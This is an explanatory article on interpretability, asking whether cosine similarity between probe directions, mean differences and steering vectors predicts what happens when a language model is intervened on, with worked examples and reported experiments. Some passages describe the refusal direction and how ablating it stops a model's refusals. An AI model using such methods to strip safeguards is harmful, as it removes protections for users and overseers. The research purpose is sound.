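# Does similarity between learned directions in a neural network predict the effect of intervening on them?

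## What a learned direction is and why two of them are compared

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of calculations, each of which produces a list of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how these networks work, often summarise a concept or behaviour as a single direction in the space of those lists. For example, one direction might represent French text and another a chat model's refusal of dangerous requests. Researchers can compare two directions by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is a number from -1 to 1. People often cite this cosine as evidence about language models, and they also use it to guess what will happen when they intervene on a model along one of the directions. How reliable that guess is depends on what the two directions are and which claim the cosine is meant to support.

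### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An activation is the vector of numbers the network holds at one layer and one token position while processing an input. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that an activation has 1,536 entries in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

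In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the activation at each position starts as a fixed vector for the token there. Each layer adds two vectors to it. Attention computes one from the activations at this position and earlier ones, and a small network called an MLP computes the other from this position alone. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Researchers who add a vector to the stream are using the same operation as the layers.

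In a toy model whose activations have three entries, suppose the activations at some layer are (4, 1, 5) and (4, 3, 3) on two requests that the model declines, and (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, -1) on two that it answers. The averages are (4, 2, 4) for the declined pair and (1, 2, 0) for the answered pair, and their difference is (3, 0, 4). This is a mean difference, the average activation on examples with a concept minus the average on examples without it. It is also a learned direction, which is a vector in activation space that someone has estimated from data and linked to a concept or behaviour. Its length is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, the distance between the two averages. Dividing by that length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has the same direction but length 1. The vector is not stored in the network's parameters, and it depends as much on the researcher's choice of examples as on the model.

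### The linear representation hypothesis

Using one direction to represent a concept relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues gave the hypothesis this now usual wording in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its appeal to word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as though one fixed displacement changed the gender of a word. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as a sum, in which each concept has its own vector and the activation is the total of the vectors for all the concepts present. If that were literally true, and if all other concepts were equally common in both sets of examples,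 the mean difference would recover the concept's vector exactly.

The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent all the features they use as directions. The weak version is that they represent some of them this way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is hard to refute because any failed case can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity is definite only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. A cosine between two directions needs the same details.

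*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect straight lines, at least near the output. It analyses a simplified setting in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine the next word. "King" and "queen" differ in one such concept, so learning to predict the next word includes a two-class problem of telling them apart. For this kind of problem, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, settles on a particular separating direction, which is the same for every pair of words that differs in that concept. The cosine between the difference vectors of any two such pairs therefore tends to 1. The proof holds the context vectors fixed, simplifies the loss and concerns the vectors attached to output words, so it does not guarantee the same result in the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

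*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "linear". The first is that the differences between paired examples all lie along one line. The second is that a linear formula can measure the concept from the activation. The third is that adding a suitable vector can change the concept without changing others.

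### Reading and writing

A probe direction is used to read whether a concept is present in an activation, without changing how the model runs. The score is the dot product of the direction and the activation, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A probe fitted to the four toy requests might have the direction w = (1, 2, 2). The declined request with activation (4, 1, 5) then scores 1×4 + 2×1 + 2×5 = 16. The other declined request also scores 16, and both answered requests score 5, so any threshold between 5 and 16 separates the two groups.

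A steering vector is used to change a network's activations. In activation addition, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the coefficient α sets the size and sign of the change. Adding the mean difference (3, 0, 4) to (1, 1, 1), the activation of an answered request, gives (4, 1, 5), the activation of a declined one. The remaining layers then compute from the altered activation, so the output may change. The same α can produce changes of quite different sizes, because some methods first rescale v to a standard length and others don't.

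Directional ablation subtracts an activation's component along the unit vector r̂, so the activation h becomes h - (r̂·h)r̂. For h = (4, 1, 5) and r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the dot product is 6.4, so ablation subtracts (3.84, 0, 5.12) and leaves (0.16, 1, -0.12), which has no component along r̂. Ablation removes more from activations with a larger component along r̂, whereas addition shifts every activation by the same amount. The original length of the steering vector does not affect ablation.

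A probe direction and a steering vector for the same model and layer have the same number of entries, so nothing stops anyone from computing a cosine between them. The formula divides the dot product by the product of the lengths:

cos(w, r) = (w·r) / (‖w‖ ‖r‖)

For w = (1, 2, 2) and r = (3, 0, 4), the dot product is 3 + 0 + 8 = 11 and the lengths are 3 and 5, so the cosine is 11/15, or about 0.73, which is an angle of roughly 43 degrees. Two directions for one concept can differ, as they do here. A cosine of 1 means the directions coincide, 0 means they are at right angles (orthogonal), and -1 means they are opposite. Multiplying either vector by a positive number leaves the cosine unchanged, so the cosine contains no information about the size of an intervention, or dose.

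Two vectors can have the same number of entries and still be different kinds of object. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) places steering vectors in activation space and probe directions in its dual, the space of linear rules that turn an activation into a number. A shopping basket and a price list are related in the same way. Each has one entry per product, and multiplying each quantity by its price and adding the results gives the bill. If the shop starts counting eggs by the dozen instead of singly, the quantity is divided by 12 and the price is multiplied by 12, so the bill stays the same.

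Suppose the toy model's last layer multiplies the first entry of every activation by ten, and the step that produces the output divides it by ten. The outputs stay the same, but the mean difference is now (30, 0, 4), and the probe that gives the same scores as before is (0.1, 2, 2). Their dot product is still 11, but their cosine has dropped from 0.73 to 0.13. Park and colleagues show that real language models have this freedom at the output, because the training objective depends only on the probabilities, and families of rescaled and sheared representations give the same probabilities. Comparing a probe with a steering vector becomes meaningful once someone has fixed a geometry, and using ordinary cosine fixes one by default. Yao and colleagues do not conclude that the comparison is meaningless.

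### The refusal direction

The standard example in this literature is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on requests it declines and on requests it answers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes it this way at each layer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the source of the original method, sorted requests by their content instead, comparing 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones. The two ways of sorting differ only when a model complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one.

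Arditi and colleagues averaged activations to compute a candidate vector at every layer and at each of the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. They then tested every candidate on separate validation requests and chose one based on whether removing it stopped refusals, whether adding it caused them, and whether the model otherwise behaved much as before. A cosine with this vector therefore measures similarity to a direction they chose for its effects under intervention.

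For activation addition, they added the chosen vector at full length, at the layer it came from and at all token positions. For ablation, they used only its unit vector, at every layer and position. Yao and colleagues object that a displacement with a length is a different mathematical object from a pure direction, and that the case for "a single refusal direction" depends on treating evidence about each as evidence about the same thing. Both operations are legitimate, but the combined conclusion is stronger than what either one establishes.

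### Five claims that a cosine is used to support

Papers report a cosine in support of at least five different claims:

1. Two estimates recover one direction.
2. The model represents two concepts in a related way.
3. Pushing along one direction does what pushing along the other does.
4. The model itself uses both directions in the same way.
5. A low cosine means that intervening on one direction leaves the other behaviour alone.

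Claims 1 and 2 are about geometry, or where activations lie, so researchers can test them by collecting more activations without intervening on the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) makes a claim of the first kind when it compares mean differences with directions from logistic regression, a common way to fit a probe, and takes a cosine close to 1 as a sign that both methods found nearly the same direction. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) makes a claim of the second kind when it compares directions for anger, happiness, surprise and sadness in a speech model. Geometry can mislead here too, because if the same people recorded the angry and the happy examples, their voices can enter both directions and make them more similar for reasons unrelated to emotion.

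Claims 3, 4 and 5 are about what the model would do if someone changed its activations. The reasoning behind claim 3 is that if the vector for behaviour A partly points along the vector for behaviour B, then steering towards A also moves the model towards B. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the assumption behind a common precaution. Before using a new steering vector, people check its cosine with other directions, especially the refusal direction, to anticipate cross-effects. A cross-effect is the effect on behaviour B of steering with A's vector. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) considers the same idea as an explanation of cross-effects already observed. One test is to subtract from A's vector its projection onto B's and steer with what is left. If overlap were the whole explanation, B should no longer change.

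Claim 4 is stronger than claim 3. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a representation has formed, meaning that a linear formula can recover a feature from the activations, from whether it is used, meaning that later computation depends on it. A probe can recover information that has no influence on the output. Changing the output by adding a vector doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction either, since the vector may cause refusals by a route that no ordinary prompt activates. Wollschläger and colleagues raise this doubt about refusal directions they constructed, asking whether the directions are "merely latent properties of the network". To find out, they searched for input text that would move the activations along such a direction.

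Claim 5 is that if two directions are dissimilar, intervening on one will not disturb the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this, under the name disentanglement, among the properties that a linear representation might have: feature directions are orthogonal, so changing one leaves the rest untouched. The method in *Angular Steering* (2025) relies on it, rotating activations within a two-dimensional plane on the expectation that other features lie nearly at right angles to that plane. Wollschläger and colleagues set out algebra that partly supports the claim. If r·v = 0 and v has length 1, removing v from an activation does not change its dot product with r. In the toy model, v = (0, 1, 0) is orthogonal to r = (3, 0, 4); ablating v turns (4, 1, 5) into (4, 0, 5), and the dot product with r is 32 both times. But the identity covers only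 a score at the layer where the ablation takes place. The behaviour also depends on all the later layers, which are not linear and can turn a change along v into a change along r.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) distinguishes representational alignment, which is measured by cosine, from causal cross-behaviour transfer, which is measured by intervening. The cosine between directions A and B is the same in either order, but the effect of steering along A on behaviour B must be measured separately from the effect of steering along B on behaviour A, and the two need not be equal. Cosine alone guarantees that two directions have the same effect only when it is exactly 1, because vectors with the same direction and length, added at the same layer and positions, are the same intervention.

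## Why the best detector of a concept is often not its best steering vector

A probe direction and a steering vector for the same concept almost never have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. Estimation noise causes some of the difference, but the two would usually differ even with unlimited data because researchers choose them by different criteria. A good probe direction minimizes the overlap between the two classes' scores, so it depends on how much activations vary within each class. The usual steering vector is the difference between the class means, which doesn't depend on that variation.

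### What each extraction method optimises

Of all unit vectors, the one along the mean difference Δμ gives the largest gap between the two classes' average scores. For the toy requests in the previous section, that vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the gap is 5. But individual scores can be far from their class average, so the two sets of scores can still overlap heavily. Researchers often call steering with this vector contrastive activation addition.

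The Fisher discriminant is the direction that maximizes the gap between the two classes' average scores relative to the spread of scores within each class. If both classes have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it.

Logistic regression models the probability that an example has the concept as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps w short. Under the same Gaussian assumption, and with enough data, w points along the Fisher discriminant. Real probes rarely have enough data, because activations have thousands of entries. With fewer examples than entries, some flat boundary usually separates the training set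 perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a logistic probe then approaches the maximum-margin direction as its penalty shrinks to zero. The maximum-margin boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples, so its direction depends on a small number of borderline cases.

Direct optimisation is the only one of these four methods whose objective includes the model's output. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) freeze a model, add a vector v to its activation, and adjust v to make a correct final answer as probable as possible. Arditi and colleagues also used the output, but only to choose among many mean differences, keeping one that changed refusals.

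### Why the discriminant tilts away from the mean difference

For a probe direction w, the gap between the average scores is w·Δμ. The variance of the scores within a class is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry of the activation, and the other cells record how pairs of entries vary together. The Fisher discriminant maximises

J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

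At the maximum the gradient is zero, which requires Σw to be a multiple of Δμ. The length of w does not affect J, so we can take that multiple to be 1 and solve:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

If the entries vary independently, the discriminant divides each entry of the mean difference Δμ by that entry's variance, so an entry with twice the standard deviation gets a quarter of the weight. The discriminant points along Δμ only when the covariance matrix Σ scales Δμ without changing its direction, for example when activations vary equally in every direction.

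When entries vary together, the discriminant can put weight on an entry unrelated to the concept. A brain-imaging paper, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives a simple example. One measurement is the target minus some noise, and another is the noise alone. Adding them recovers the target perfectly, so the best decoder weights both equally, even though the second is unrelated to the target. In a language model, a steering vector built from such weights would change the noise entry as much as the informative one.

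### A two-coordinate example

Suppose activations have two entries and the mean difference is (1, 2). Within each class, the first entry has variance 1, the second has variance 16, and the two vary independently. The second entry has the bigger average gap, but that gap is only half of its standard deviation, whereas the gap in the first entry is one full standard deviation. The discriminant is (1/1, 2/16) = (1, 0.125). Its cosine with the mean difference is

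(1×1 + 2×0.125) / (√5 × √1.0156) = 0.55

which is an angle of about 56 degrees. With Gaussian classes, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the gap between average scores in standard deviations and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The discriminant has a gap of 1.25 and a variance of 1.25, so d′ is 1.12 and the AUROC is 0.79. The mean difference has a gap of 5 but a variance of 65, so d′ is 0.62 and the AUROC is 0.67.

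We can steer equally hard with both vectors by scaling each to length 1 (a later section covers better ways of matching doses). The discriminant becomes (0.99, 0.12) and the mean difference becomes (0.45, 0.89). If the later layers respond only to the second entry, the discriminant, which is the better detector, has about a seventh of the mean difference's effect. If they respond only to the first entry, it has 2.2 times the effect. The two vectors have equal effects when the later layers are about 1.4 times as sensitive to the first entry as to the second.

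The cosine is 0.55 in all these cases, and the AUROCs are 0.79 and 0.67. The means and covariances describe the activations at one layer, so they contain no information about which entries the later layers use. Another section discusses how sensitive those layers are to each entry.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem before interpretability researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) contrasts a surgeon, who needs to know where a cognitive function originates before removing tissue, with someone building a brain–computer interface for paralysed patients, who needs to decode signals accurately. A decoder's weights form a filter that extracts a signal from the measurements, while the corresponding pattern describes how the signal appears in them. A sensor that records only noise has a pattern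 value near zero, but the filter may give it a large weight because subtracting its noise cleans up the other sensors' measurements.

Haufe and colleagues turn a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of the data. The full formula, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* applies to a speech decoder, also divides by the variance of the decoder's output. For a single filter, this division changes the pattern's length but not its direction.

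The overall covariance of the activations has two parts, the within-class covariance Σ and the spread that comes from having two classes with different means. If a fraction π of the examples has the concept, the pattern of any probe w is

Σw + π(1 − π)(Δμ·w)Δμ

The second term always points along the mean difference Δμ. For the Fisher discriminant, Σw equals Δμ, so the whole pattern is a multiple of Δμ. In the example above, with classes of equal size, multiplying (1, 0.125) by the overall covariance gives (1.3125, 2.625), which is 1.3125 times (1, 2).

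*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports the same relation for 150 trained probes, from 25 tasks, three layers and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between a probe's pattern and the mean difference is 0.99 in both models, while the median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern is only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The 0.99 is partly to be expected, because the first term of the formula is small for any probe that gives all members of a class nearly the same score, and these patterns come from each probe's own training data. The low cosines are more informative, because a researcher who found 0.23 between a probe and a steering vector might conclude that they represent different concepts, even though both came from the same two groups of activations.

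The probe weights also depend more on the training sample than the mean difference does. The same paper trained each probe five times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between those two versions was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the mean difference.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports much closer agreement between logistic-regression directions and mean differences. For compassion, their cosines averaged over layers are 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, they are 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations overlap more. The paper attributes the lower value to this overlap, which makes the classifier rotate its boundary to improve accuracy. This is the tilt derived above. The paper adds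 that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases. That is reasonable for a detector, but a cosine can't show which vector would steer better.

The studies differ in concepts, models and data, so it is not settled why some find 0.99 and others 0.23. The way the probe is fitted probably contributes to the gap. A strong penalty on w keeps all predicted probabilities near one half, so every example has about equal influence and, with balanced classes, w points in nearly the same direction as the mean difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* converts its probe weights back by dividing each one by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation entry, which is what one does after fitting a probe to standardised activations. Together, standardising and converting back divide each entry of the mean difference by roughly the variance of that activation entry, so even a strongly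 penalised probe would tilt as in the two-coordinate example. A cosine between a probe and a mean difference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the penalty and whether the activations were standardised.

### Testing the directions in between

The idea that a worse detector might steer better is a few years old. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Li and colleagues (2023) and Marks and Tegmark in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024) each compared a trained probe with the mean difference and found that the mean difference can steer better. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that the two can detect equally well but differ as interventions. Comparing two fixed vectors doesn't show whether a vector between them would steer better than either. A vector may also steer better simply because it disturbs the model more.

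Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested a whole family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, so λ is added to the variance of every entry before the correction. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 0 gives the discriminant, (1, 0.125). Setting λ to 8.5, the average of the two variances, gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.78), whose cosine with the mean difference is 0.90. As λ grows further, the direction approaches that of the mean difference, (1, 2). The average within-class variance is about 0.01 per entry in one of their models and several thousand in another, so they express λ in multiples of this average, which they call τ. They had fewer examples than dimensions, so Σ had no inverse and they could not compute a Fisher discriminant. As λ shrinks towards 0, their direction instead approaches that of the part of the mean difference at right angles to every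 direction in which the training examples vary within a class.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, steering each at a layer a little before the middle. The truthfulness data were the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with true and false answers to each. The steering effect for truthfulness is how much steering raises the log-likelihood of a true answer relative to that of the most likely false one. The sentiment data were 2,000 Yelp reviews. The steering effect for sentiment is how far steering shifts the prediction of the next word after "Overall, the experience was" towards eight positive words, such as "great", and away from eight negative ones.

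They steered with 14 directions for each model and concept, at six strengths per direction. They measured how much each intervention changed the next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They then compared the steering effects of all the directions at the same small divergence, so that no direction could rank higher just by disturbing the model more on unrelated text.

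In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, AUROCs fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ, which is closer to the mean difference. In Gemma, the most extreme case, the mean differences barely detect truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) or sentiment (0.63), but adding them still changes the model's behaviour.

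How much the choice of direction matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, steering with the direction at λ = τ has 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference, and no direction clearly beats the mean difference. The largest gain, 9.6% in Qwen, fell just short of the 10% threshold set in advance. For sentiment, the best detector steers about as well as the mean difference (99% to 111% of its effect), and a direction between the two steers 27% to 56% better than the mean difference.

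Part of that contrast arises because probing and steering used different texts. For sentiment, the probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained its first 24 words and the closing phrase. The authors repeated the experiment with the same texts for probing and steering. The table scales effects so that the mean difference has an effect of 1. For the last two columns, they chose the best-steering direction on one half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half.

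| Concept | Model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best-steering direction, original texts | Best-steering direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
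| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the sentiment results look much more like the truthfulness results. The direction at τ becomes a weak steering vector, and the advantage of the in-between direction disappears in Llama and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, the near-best detector instead steers 30% better than the mean difference, mostly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19. So using the mean difference for steering is not a safe general rule either, even though the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best detector was in all six matched combinations.

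That ordering is the paper's most robust result. It held in 59 of 60 combinations in a repeat of the test at ten depths in each model, using a coarser set of six directions. The exception is an early layer of Llama, where adding the mean difference did not make the model more truthful. The ordering also held when activations were rotated towards a direction instead of having it added, in the four combinations where rotation could reach the same side effect. The size of the advantage, and whether an in-between direction beats the mean difference, varied with the layer and the type of intervention.

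The paper also predicts the steering curve from geometry, assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes behaviour. A direction's relative effect should then be its cosine with the mean difference, multiplied by how much harder it can push within the side-effect budget. For truthfulness in Llama, the predicted values are 0.38 at τ and 0.74 at 10τ, and the measured values are 0.21 and 0.74. Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured curves have correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. So within this family, similarity to the mean difference is a good guide to which directions steer well.

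Similarity to the mean difference is a poorer guide to how well a vector steers. For truthfulness in Gemma at τ, the predicted value is 0.33 and the measured value is 0.64. For sentiment in Qwen at 100τ, the predicted value is 1.19 and the measured value is 1.51, so the part of the vector at right angles to the mean difference was also changing the output. The good correlations also come from directions that were all derived from one mean difference by a single formula, so they may not hold for a vector for another concept.

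The gap between detecting and steering was smaller for a third concept, "unknown". Each model was asked 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, and the direction for "unknown" was computed from the questions it never answered correctly in six attempts. Adding the mean difference made the models say "I don't know" more often on questions where they had given inconsistent wrong answers, by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Adding the best detector instead raised the rate by 32, 28 and 18 points with the same level of side effects. The detector was clearly the weaker steering vector only in Llama.

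The truthfulness and sentiment effects are measured as changes in log-likelihoods and word odds, so a direction may score well without changing which answer a model gives. The side-effect budget covers only unrelated sentences, not the questions or reviews themselves. The study also tests only three models and three concepts. Still, the result is strong enough to support the paper's practical advice to check how well a probe direction steers before reusing it as a steering vector.

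### A concept that a probe can read and no vector could steer

Sometimes none of the candidate vectors works for steering. Nwadike and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining six numbers to reach a target, backtracking from dead ends when needed. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. They then tried steering with probe directions, mean differences and directly optimised vectors, at many token positions and in many parts of the network, but none of these worked.

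None of these steering methods reliably improved the answers. In tests on 256 problems, the mean difference corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4, and direct optimisation corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Steering with probe directions at all 22 attention heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7. The interventions did affect other things, such as the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked.

Tuning the directly optimised vectors to make correct answers more probable did not make the model's newly generated solutions correct more often. In most parts of the network, these vectors were also about as far from the plane of the probe and the mean difference as a random vector would be. Steering may have failed because the correct next step differs from puzzle to puzzle, so there may be no single vector that helps in general. Sentiment is different because the same words are positive in every review.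 The experiment tested only one very small model on one task, so it doesn't rule out a steerable correctness direction in larger models. But it shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that steering will work, whichever extraction method is used.

### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

The difference between reading and writing also matters when researchers take a direction from model A and use it in model B. The two models have different activation spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so the direction must be translated. Sadeghi and Becker ran the same neutral texts through both models and fitted a linear map M from A's activations to B's, and a separate map N from B's to A's.

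A steering vector v is a displacement, so the map M from model A's space to model B's space translates it to Mv. A probe w is a scoring rule, so translating it requires the map N from B's space to A's. To score an activation h from B, we translate h into A's space as Nh and then apply w. The score is w·(Nh) = (Nᵀw)·h, so the translated probe is Nᵀw. Prices and quantities in the previous section needed different conversions for the same reason.

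Moving a direction between models with the wrong rule can remove most or all of its effect. Gemma's mean differences, when moved into other models with the displacement rule, had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences. With the probe rule, they had between -13% and 7%. Probes failed similarly when moved into Gemma with the displacement rule.

With the correct rule for each, probes transferred better than mean differences. Across 12 combinations of concept, source model and target model, a transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of the 12. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the 12 cases involve only three models and so are not independent, and nine of them are inconclusive by thresholds set in advance.

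AUROC also overstates how well the probes did, because it changes little near its maximum of 1. When separation is measured in standard deviations instead, the probes kept 65% to 79% of it and did better in 9 of 12 cases. The authors fitted the maps on neutral text, and the maps were less accurate on the truthfulness and sentiment texts, so some of the lost steering effect may come from the translation rather than from differences between the models.

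Two of the transfers show that a vector can steer a model effectively despite having a low cosine with the model's own vector. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen, once moved into Gemma, had cosines of -0.17 and -0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment mean difference. They still steered Gemma in the right direction, with 72% and 70% of the mean difference's effect. This is probably because most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, where the transferred vectors differ from it. For directions from further back in the family, where the covariance correction suppresses those unrelated parts, the cosines rose to 0.50 for Llama's vector and 0.64 for Qwen's.

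## Computing the similarity and deciding whether it is high

A cosine of 0.6 between two learned directions can be close to the highest value that estimation noise allows, or barely above the value that two meaningless directions from the same data would give. To tell which, a researcher needs to know both values, which are called the noise ceiling and the baseline. Both depend on how the researcher computed the directions.

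### Choices that change the number

The prompt format can change a steering vector's direction almost completely. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* built vectors from the same datasets with different prompt formats, and the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Even among formats that already had part of the answer filled in, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.86.

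It also matters which layers the vectors come from. The residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer, so the cosine between a vector from layer 5 and one from layer 20 can be computed. But this comparison assumes that each entry means the same thing at both layers, which Yao and colleagues point out need not be true. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built vectors that make a model more likely to mention a hint in its prompt. They chose the layer separately for each of three datasets. In Gemma-3 12B, one dataset's vector came from an early layer and did not align with the other two, possibly because of the difference in depth.

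Token position raises a similar problem. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compares text and image vectors for the same concept in models that generate both. The text vectors came from the last token of sentences such as "a person is happy", while the image vectors came from an average over all of an image's tokens. For five of the eight concepts, the cosines were between 0.14 and 0.60. They may be below 1 partly because the image vectors were averaged over tokens and the text vectors were not.

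Centring means subtracting an average before computing the cosine. Raw activations usually share a large common component, which makes all of them look similar. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, two unrelated recordings had a cosine of 0.713 in an emotion classifier's embedding space before centring. A mean difference doesn't need centring, because the subtraction already cancels the common component.

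Removing what several directions have in common is a different operation, and it can change the sign of their cosine similarity. With only two directions, subtracting their average from each always gives a cosine of -1. In the same speech study, removing the axis that the four emotion directions most shared changed the cosine between angry and happy from 0.69 to -0.56. Only the 0.69 includes whatever separates emotional speech in general from neutral speech.

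When a direction is the difference between two class means, the sign of its cosine with another direction depends on which mean the researcher subtracts. Principal component analysis, which finds the axis of greatest variation, leaves the sign arbitrary. The absolute cosine is appropriate for directional ablation, which has the same effect if the direction is reversed. The sign matters for activation addition, because a vector and its opposite push activations in opposite directions.

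### Baselines, from the easiest to beat to the hardest

The most common baseline is a pair of random directions. If we take one as the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the other, which is a random unit vector. The squares of its d entries add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero, but projecting one direction onto the other keeps only 0.25% of its squared length. A similarity can therefore be well above this baseline and still be small.

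Published comparisons often use only random directions as a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues report cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 among three of their four hint vectors in Gemma-3 12B, compared with 0 ± 0.02 for random directions. Zeng and colleagues use a random baseline of ±0.03. Both results rule out chance overlap between arbitrary directions, but vectors computed from real activations are not arbitrary.

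Activations vary far more along some axes than others. A difference between two averages tends to lie along the high-variance axes even when the two groups differ only by chance, so two unrelated differences overlap more than random directions do. A covariance-matched baseline takes this into account by drawing random vectors with the same covariance as the activations. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal axis, the typical size of the cosine between two such vectors is roughly

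√(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ

The typical cosine equals 1/√d when all the variances are the same. If instead 10 of 4,096 axes have variance 400 and the rest have variance 1, those 10 axes hold about half of the total variance, and the typical cosine is roughly 0.15, ten times as large as for random directions.

For a label-shuffled baseline, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the class labels and reruns the whole extraction on the real activations, including any search for the best layer. The observed cosine counts as high only if few of the cosines from shuffled labels reach it. This baseline is close to the covariance-matched one when the two mean differences come from separate datasets, but much stricter when they share examples.

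Subtracting the same average from two groups' averages can make the resulting directions similar even when the groups don't differ. Suppose a researcher computes directions for anger and surprise as a - n and b - n, where a and b are the averages for the two emotions and n is the neutral average. If all three groups are equally large samples from one distribution, a, b and n differ from the true mean only by independent noise vectors of about the same length s, nearly at right angles to each other. The dot product (a - n)·(b - n) is about s² because both differences include the noise in n, and each difference has a squared length of about 2s², so the expected cosine is about 0.5. Shuffling all three groups together reproduces this value, but the random baseline stays near 0 and the covariance-matched baseline near 0.15.

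One weakness of shuffling is that it also removes accidental differences between the classes. If the positive examples of both concepts are longer than the negative ones, both directions contain a component for length, and their cosine will exceed the shuffled baseline for that reason alone. A researcher can detect this by building directions for unrelated concepts from examples with the same templates and length imbalance.

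### The noise ceiling

Estimation noise also limits how high a cosine can be. Suppose an estimate is the true direction v plus noise e, where e is nearly at right angles to v. Its reliability is

r = ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + ‖e‖²)

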